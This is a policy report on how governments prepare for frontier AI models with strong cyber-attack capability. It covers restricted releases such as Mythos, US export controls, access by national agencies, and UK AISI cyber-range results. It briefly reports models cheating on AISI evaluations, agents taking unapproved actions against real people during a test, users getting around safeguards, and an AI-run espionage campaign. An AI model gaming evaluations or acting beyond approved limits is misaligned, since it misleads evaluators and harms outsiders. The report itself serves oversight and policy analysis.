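# How governments prepare for the cyber risk of frontier AI models they cannot yet test

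## Why must governments prepare for AI models they cannot test?

Since April 2026, developers have released the AI models most capable of finding and exploiting software flaws only to organisations that they or a government have approved, a practice called restricted release. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but declined to offer to the public. Ministries, banks and power companies around the world run much of the same software, so a model that can break into it concerns every government, including those that have never been able to try the model. Those governments have had to base their plans on what the developer has said and what a few public testing institutes have published.

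### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and runs firewalls and other critical equipment. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it remotely.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that nobody who could fix it knows about. FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video, contained one for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

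An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to give an attacker something they should not have. The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, describes one for wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. An attacker could use it to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, then run a fake bank site that looked legitimate to customers.

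The wolfSSL flaw now has a patch, a change that removes the flaw, but a patch protects a device only after someone installs it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the time between a patch's release and its installation the "patch gap". They call a flaw that is public but still open on some machines an N-day. They consider N-days in some ways more dangerous than flaws that are not yet public, because the patch shows an attacker where to look.

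A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) includes Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini systems among its examples. These are all closed models, which run only on servers that the developer controls or licenses, so the developer can refuse or withdraw access. With an open-weight model, anyone who has suitable hardware can download the parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run the model privately. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Once copies of an open-weight model are in circulation, nobody can recall them.

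Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer can loosen them for particular users. For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets approved penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission, use a Claude model to develop exploits. The company's filters may block this work for other customers.

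A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions for a task. Anthropic gives qualifying security teams a harness that helps Claude map a codebase, start subordinate copies of the model to scan it, sort the findings and write reports. Any measured result therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic said its staff had used Mythos Preview in the weeks before the announcement to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. The company claimed that the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at this work, and that it had made nearly all of the finds described in detail without human steering. One was a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system on most of the world's servers, that let an ordinary user take complete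 control of a machine. Maintainers had already patched that chain and the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details, which it can later use to prove what it knew that day. Withholding the details protects users while a fix is pending, but it also meant that in April outsiders could not check most of the count.

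Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call it "strikingly capable" at security tasks in particular. Anthropic attributes this to the model's skill in coding and reasoning. If that is right, other developers who improve their models' coding will probably produce similar security capabilities, whether or not they intend to.

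Anthropic withheld the model partly because it could find software flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's testers were most concerned about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of exploits and then join those blocks into complete attacks. In May, Anthropic added that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

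Anthropic supplied the model through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. The eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. No government was on the launch list, although Anthropic said it was in discussions with American officials.

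On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing in the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that the company declined to name them, and the names that circulate come from the press. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among them. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* gives a third-hand list of fourteen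 countries, including India, that rests on one unnamed source. A country's place on that list means that some organisation there got the model, not necessarily the government.

Organisations spent the two months before the expansion lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The same article describes a similar two-tier system at OpenAI, so more than one company restricts release.

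### How much the model had found

Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It gave examples of what the partners found but did not break down their share. Cloudflare, for instance, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

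The figures for open-source software are more informative because people outside the company checked some of them. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it reported as high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the rating. The model was usually right that a flaw existed but fairly often overstated its severity. If the same share holds for the unchecked reports, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious flaws.

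Patches lagged far behind reports. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 had patches. The company said that most were still well within the 90 days that finders customarily wait before publishing a flaw, and that its count probably missed some fixes. It also conceded that there was a bottleneck, as some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to slow down.

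In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the veteran security writer Bruce Schneier found it suspicious that almost nothing had been patched, objected that Anthropic withheld the details, and flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He gives no measurements to support that last claim, but his complaint about openness has held up reasonably well. Garrity (2026), who tracks the project from outside, found that Anthropic did not update its public ledger of disclosed flaws from 22 May until about September. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports a newer total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, but this is some pilot participants' own count, and Anthropic published neither the severity of the flaws nor the share repaired.

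If Schneier is right, security teams in a government without access to Mythos could find many of the same vulnerabilities with models they can already get. Anthropic partly agrees. It says that many generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they are worse at exploiting what they find. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the most sophisticated vulnerabilities and about exploits, where the case for restricting Mythos was already strongest.

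### Withheld, withdrawn or not yet built

An official who says the government "has no access" to a model could mean any of three things, and each calls for a different plan.

Sometimes governments cannot test a model because its developer withholds it, as happened to most governments with Mythos Preview from April. They can still read results from those using the model, and they can apply or lobby for access. The terms of access can also change. In October 2026, Anthropic extended its Cyber Verification Program to later Mythos models, with three levels of access. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest level, while Anthropic and the US government together review applications for the highest.

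A government may also have had access to a model and lost it. In June 2026 an American export directive required a licence for Anthropic to supply its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Later that month the US authorities allowed limited access to one of the models, Mythos 5, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Such a government has learned what the model can do, but it needs a fallback for any defence it built around the model.

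In the remaining case, the capability does not exist yet but people expect it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described this situation on 30 March 2026, in findings that Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. In a realistic simulated attack on a company network, the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one from eighteen months earlier, at about £65 an attempt. No public model finished the attack. Planners can project this trend forward, but there is no model with the expected capability that they could apply to test.

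These situations can be hard to tell apart in practice. Eight days after the NCSC's post, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said partners had already been using it for several weeks. By late May, Anthropic could report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had seen Mythos Preview complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. The NCSC's statement about public models was correct, but a foreign ministry that read it in March as a guide to all existing models would have mistaken a withheld capability for a future one.

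### Two dates to estimate

In each situation, a planner has to estimate when the country's defenders will get the model and when attackers will have one as good.

Defenders have gained access to Mythos at very different times. Some Glasswing partners had it weeks before the public announcement, while the June group got it about eight weeks after the announcement at the earliest. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reported that India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, had access by early November. That was about seven months after the announcement.

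A forecast by Anthropic is the obvious starting point for estimating when attackers could have models of this class. On 2 June, the company said it expected many other AI companies to have them within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that those companies could release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic sells security products, so it has some interest in making the threat seem urgent. The forecast is also about companies, not attackers. Attackers would get such a model later than companies if every company that reached this level kept its model closed and well guarded, and sooner than forecast if someone stole one.

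Attackers are already using AI models rather than waiting for the best one. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its commercial coding tool against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic labelled the campaign GTG-1002 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. However, people had to check the model's output, which included credentials that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries. The account comes from the developer's own investigation. It is good evidence that capable attackers already use such models, but weaker evidence that the models can manage without supervision.

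Between the two dates, a government can use the model before facing an equally capable one. On Anthropic's forecast, CERT-In could have from one to seven months. One month is short because Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and every agency that runs the software then has to test and install the fix.

Governments without access to the model are affected too, because they have to patch the flaws that others find with it. By May, one release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Attackers can use each patch to find a way into machines that have not yet received it, so a government without the model has to start patching as soon as others have the model.

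## Who decides which governments get access?

A government outside the United States needs both the developer and the US government to agree before it can use the strongest American cyber models. The developer chooses its customers, and the US government has had a say in that choice since June 2026. In the first two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company's decision mattered most, even for US government agencies.

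### American agencies in April

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian body that helps American government offices, banks and power plants defend their networks. It did not have Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. CISA and Anthropic declined to comment. Earlier that month, an Anthropic official had said the company had briefed CISA on what the model could do. If the sources were right, CISA, much like a foreign ministry, had the developer's description of the model but no means of checking it.

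Other parts of the same government did have the model. According to Axios, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, was using it, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, was reportedly trying it too. The NSA was using Anthropic's most capable model even though the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after contract talks over the military use of its models broke down.

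The national cyber director and the Treasury were negotiating access for more civilian agencies. By then, CISA had lost over a third of its staff, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. It is unclear whether the staff losses or the proposed cut slowed its request.

CISA seems to have received the model around 10 June. In *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 17 June that the agency had gained full access about a week earlier but still had no clear guidance from the White House. His sources, too, are unnamed. If both reports are right, CISA waited about nine weeks after the public announcement, while dozens of private organisations were already using the model. Saying in April that "the United States" had Mythos would therefore have been misleading, because the NSA had it but CISA, which advises hospitals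 and utilities, did not.

### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a formal part in deciding who gets such models first. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells several agencies to design a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
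2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before supplying it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together select the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

Developers take part voluntarily, and under the order, this section cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence. The administration had considered going further. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory, and a later one allowed 90 days for the review. The article also cites Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared that an administration could use the choice of partners against companies it was in conflict with.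 Anthropic was already in such a conflict, suing over the supply-chain designation.

The order does not mention allied governments. It lists federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of who should get help with access. CISA had 30 days to start arranging this, though CISA itself reportedly did not yet have Mythos Preview. The order does not define "trusted partner", so a foreign cyber agency might qualify. But the agency would have to wait up to a month while the US government used the model, and American officials would help decide whether to include the agency.

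The detailed rules might have settled the question, but the White House kept them private, so an allied agency applying for access in autumn 2026 could not check whether they excluded it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the framework in August without releasing it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) still asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

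### The licence requirement of 12 June

The order's voluntary procedure did not yet exist when the government first intervened. On 9 June Anthropic had released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

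On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it takes effect without public consultation. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce reportedly sent this one because Amazon researchers had found that users could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

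The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by an American law firm. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own employees. It also applied equally to the cyber agencies of allies and rivals.

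Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. The company said its other models were unaffected, which suggests that organisations already using the older Mythos Preview kept their access. This is consistent with DiMolfetta's report that CISA had Mythos Preview on 17 June, five days after the letter.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners", all of them American organisations, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* cites reports that about 100 organisations regained access to the model. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access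 to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in the month.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

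That did not restore what foreign cyber agencies most needed. Fable 5's filters block many security requests, including requests to find vulnerabilities, and pass them to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5, the version suited to that work, was still available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was coordinating with the US government to extend it to other domestic and international partners. Washington therefore still had influence over foreign access after the legal order requiring a licence had ended.

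In the same post, Anthropic promised to give the US government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside the evaluators. The post included no similar promise to any other government.

OpenAI limited a release that month without receiving any such letter. On 26 June it announced that its new model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners because the administration had asked for this. Wingrove and Metz write that the government had approved those partners. In its own statement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming OpenAI, the company said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. On either account, a request was enough to delay access for everyone else, including foreign governments.

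### Why lawyers thought the letter new

Export law usually controls things that change hands, such as machines, designs or source code, but a customer of a closed model receives only its answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the June action the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Earlier controls mostly covered chips. A rule from January 2025 also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before its main obligations took effect.

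Commerce's past guidance complicates its position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked this power.

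The rule on "deemed exports" offers one way around the difficulty. It treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a considerable stretch to say that letting someone query a model "releases" it, because the user never sees its parameters, architecture or source code. Commerce could answer that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the replies, a technique known as distillation. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

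Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, partly because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But he wrote this on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers, which weakens that argument.

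The letter also applied to every foreign person, although one of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in specified countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about those services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying the provision so broadly.

An American customer of Fable 5 with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later without conceding the point. A favourable ruling would be of limited use to a government that depends on such a model, because the letter took effect within hours and a court would probably need far longer to undo it.

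### What other governments had

Britain had the clearest early access outside the United States. AISI had tested Mythos Preview by late May and Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but Britain still received no exception on 12 June.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not on Project Glasswing's launch list in April, but it and NATO reportedly joined in June. Anthropic did not name the new members, so it is unclear whether national agencies such as France's also joined.

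OpenAI has been more open about its European users. It says it has given its cyber models to ENISA and to the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses them to help defend civilian infrastructure, and NATO's communications agency has used them heavily. These users have access through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, or through separate arrangements with the company. OpenAI does not say when each user gained access, but it mentions a November report on ENISA's work with the models, so ENISA had them by then.

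| Date (2026) | Government body | What it had | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | US: NSA | Mythos Preview | Axios |
| April | US: CAISI | Mythos Preview, for testing | Axios, as a report |
| April | US: CISA | A briefing, no model | Axios, two unnamed sources |
| By late May | UK: AISI | Mythos Preview, for testing | Anthropic |
| Before 9 June | UK: AISI; US government | Fable 5, for testing its safeguards | Anthropic |
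| June | EU: ENISA; NATO | Places in Project Glasswing | Financial Times report, unconfirmed |
| About 10 June | US: CISA | Mythos Preview | DiMolfetta, unnamed sources |
| By early November | India: CERT-In | Mythos | The Indian Express |
| By November | EU: ENISA | OpenAI's cyber models | OpenAI |
| Start not stated | France, Germany, Poland: national cyber agencies; Ukraine: digital ministry; NATO: communications agency | OpenAI's cyber models | OpenAI |

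The table may not include every government that had access. Anthropic's June group covered more than 15 countries, and agencies in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia or Canada may have had access. The entries also describe different kinds of access. AISI had Fable 5 to test the model's safeguards, while a place in Project Glasswing lets an organisation search its own systems for flaws.

An agency that has models from both Anthropic and OpenAI can keep working if one company refuses it access or has an outage. It is less well protected against a change in US policy, because both companies are American. In June, the US government restricted both within the same two weeks, Anthropic by letter and OpenAI by request.

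### The case for restriction and the allies' objection

The argument for restricting access is that attackers cannot use a closed model they cannot reach, and every additional customer is another account that someone might steal or misuse. Anthropic accepted this reasoning when it withheld Mythos Preview. It also says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

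It is harder to tell whether the June letter kept much from attackers. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the problem with Fable 5 grave and said the export control was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including one with open weights, could find the same flaws. If so, the letter kept little from attackers and deprived defenders of two models. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake. The government's case is also stronger for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with.

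The allies objected mainly to how Washington acted. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. They also report that the French president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Taking part in a review offered no protection against losing access. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, notes that the American and British governments had both examined Fable 5 before its release.

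Some critics accept that governments may need to step in. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argued that the United States had neither a standard way to assess a frontier model's security risks nor a proportionate remedy for any it found. The Commerce Department therefore used an emergency export control, and the models were off for 18 days.

In his commentary *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects the idea that the United States deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost the models at the same time and the public version returned to everyone at once. But whatever the motive, a foreign agency using one of the models to repair its systems would have lost access to it.

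Publishing the criteria and exempting named allied agencies would address much of the complaint but create security risks. Each exempted agency would be another place from which the model could leak, and detailed criteria might reveal part of what the NSA's classified benchmark measures. Advance notice is harder to grant. If officials believe attackers are already getting past a model's safeguards, each day of warning to allies gives the attackers another day to use it. Allied governments can reasonably ask to know the rules but would be unwise to count on a warning.

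## What have the institutes with access found?

In March 2026 no publicly available AI model could complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported that two models broke into a much better defended network in every run they finished. For governments that cannot test these models, AISI's reports are the main direct evidence of what the models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish test results, but they sell the models they are reporting on. American agencies have tested some of the same models, but their benchmark under the June executive order is classified.

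### How AISI tests a model

The British government founded AISI in 2023 to give governments scientific evidence about the risks of advanced AI. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI relies on developers for access, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, as voluntary. Developers benefit from these agreements. For example, CAISI's experts found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, and showed that an attack using them worked about half the time.

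Developers often let Britain's AISI test a model before its release, and AISI has published results from these tests since November 2024. The agreements are voluntary, so the companies decide which models AISI gets and when.

AISI also tests a different version of the model from the one customers get. It runs its cyber tests with the developer's classifiers (filters that catch harmful requests) turned off, to measure the most that a model can do. The results therefore apply best to an attacker who has stolen the model or got past its safeguards, and an ordinary customer would get less help.

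Some of the tests are capture-the-flag tasks, short, self-contained puzzles in which the model finds and exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Models have improved at these quickly. In December 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from under 10 per cent two years earlier. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

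OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI later scored GPT-5.5 at 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview at 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

Each puzzle tests only one skill, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where testers can practise and measure an attack. A model on a range has to plan, keep track of what it has learned and link dozens of steps across many machines. A real operation of this kind can take human experts days or weeks.

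In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may lack the skill the test was meant to measure, so evaluators have to check how it got there. AISI has since released a tool to help them follow a model's work.

Testing can also harm outsiders. During a routine AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its standard practice. It notified GitHub, the software-hosting platform the agents had used, and worked with it to remove what they had left behind. In October AISI published the security changes it had made to its evaluations and analysed why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted as it did. A government that hopes to test such models itself will first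 need a well-isolated environment.

### "The Last Ones" and the ceiling of March 2026

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not measure whether it could break in from outside. AISI says experts built the vulnerabilities into a sequence, so a route to the end exists. Nobody defends the network, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms.

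The NCSC, Britain's cyber security centre, reported on 30 March that no public model had yet finished one simulated attack, which was almost certainly The Last Ones. An unsigned online summary, *Frontier AI Powers Offensive Cyber Ops at Scale*, describes tests of seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and on a separate industrial scenario, which matches AISI's two ranges. The NCSC's figure of about £65 per attempt is also close to the roughly $85 that The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives for a full-length AISI range test with Claude Opus 4.6, the best public model in the March tests.

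The summary gives an expert's time as 14 hours instead of 20, and says Opus 4.6 completed 18 steps, whereas AISI's April report gives an average of 16. AISI may have revised its estimate, or the summary may be wrong. But the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* that AISI later said no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones before April. So the NCSC's statement was true of this range, whichever simulation it meant.

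In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at that limit, so a patient attacker with more money might have done better.

Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial equipment, so the test gives little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

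By mid-May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger. Both versions had the same name, so an official who reads a score for "Mythos Preview" needs to check which version was tested.

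AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had been given network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Within weeks, a model exceeded the March limit, and Anthropic's partners were probably already using that model when the NCSC published its report. A government that reads "no public model can do this" should therefore start slow work, such as replacing old systems, before a testing institute confirms the next jump in capability, because there may be only weeks left afterwards.

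### How fast the ceiling moves

Range results come at irregular intervals, so AISI also tracks what it calls a cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI assigns an expert time to each task in a fixed collection, runs the models on all of them, and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, though it may not hold for tasks unlike AISI's.

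AISI then fits an exponential curve to the scores of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and about 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. On the faster trend, a government that reviewed its assumptions once a year would end each year planning for models with about a sixth of the current horizon.

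Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust given how few models it uses. Leaving out any one of them gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the work of METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering. Because METR uses different tasks, this agreement is more reassuring than a rerun of AISI's own tests would be.

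The top of the scale is much less certain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit. These tasks therefore cannot show how much harder a task either model could manage.

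The token limit makes the models look weaker than they are. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of what it allows on its ranges, so that it can compare old and new models fairly. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. The doubling time is therefore useful for deciding how often to revise a plan, but governments should not use it to predict the month when attackers will be able to break into a particular kind of system, and AISI makes no such prediction.

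### Zero Energy

The obvious objection to The Last Ones is that real companies have defences that it lacks. After April, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for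 attacks.

Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route to the goal in this range. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to a second-hand account in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI gave them no hints beyond the goal, which was to obtain a stored form of the password for the research network's main administrator account.

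The results, published on 1 December, covered three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

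Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence, but it does not prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would get the same result about one time in twenty. Even at that rate, and at a few hundred dollars an attempt, many criminals could afford this kind of attack if they had the model without its safeguards.

AISI also reported that the models worked in ways it had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. According to CursDeGuvernare, this supports OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models reach the "critical" level of cyber capability, a threshold the company sets itself.

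In AISI's July study, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to completing The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which is hardened. Success against weak defences therefore did not mean that a model could beat strong ones. Hardening kept out Sol, one of the strongest models of the summer, but not GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Good defences gave governments time against each generation of models, about two months in this case.

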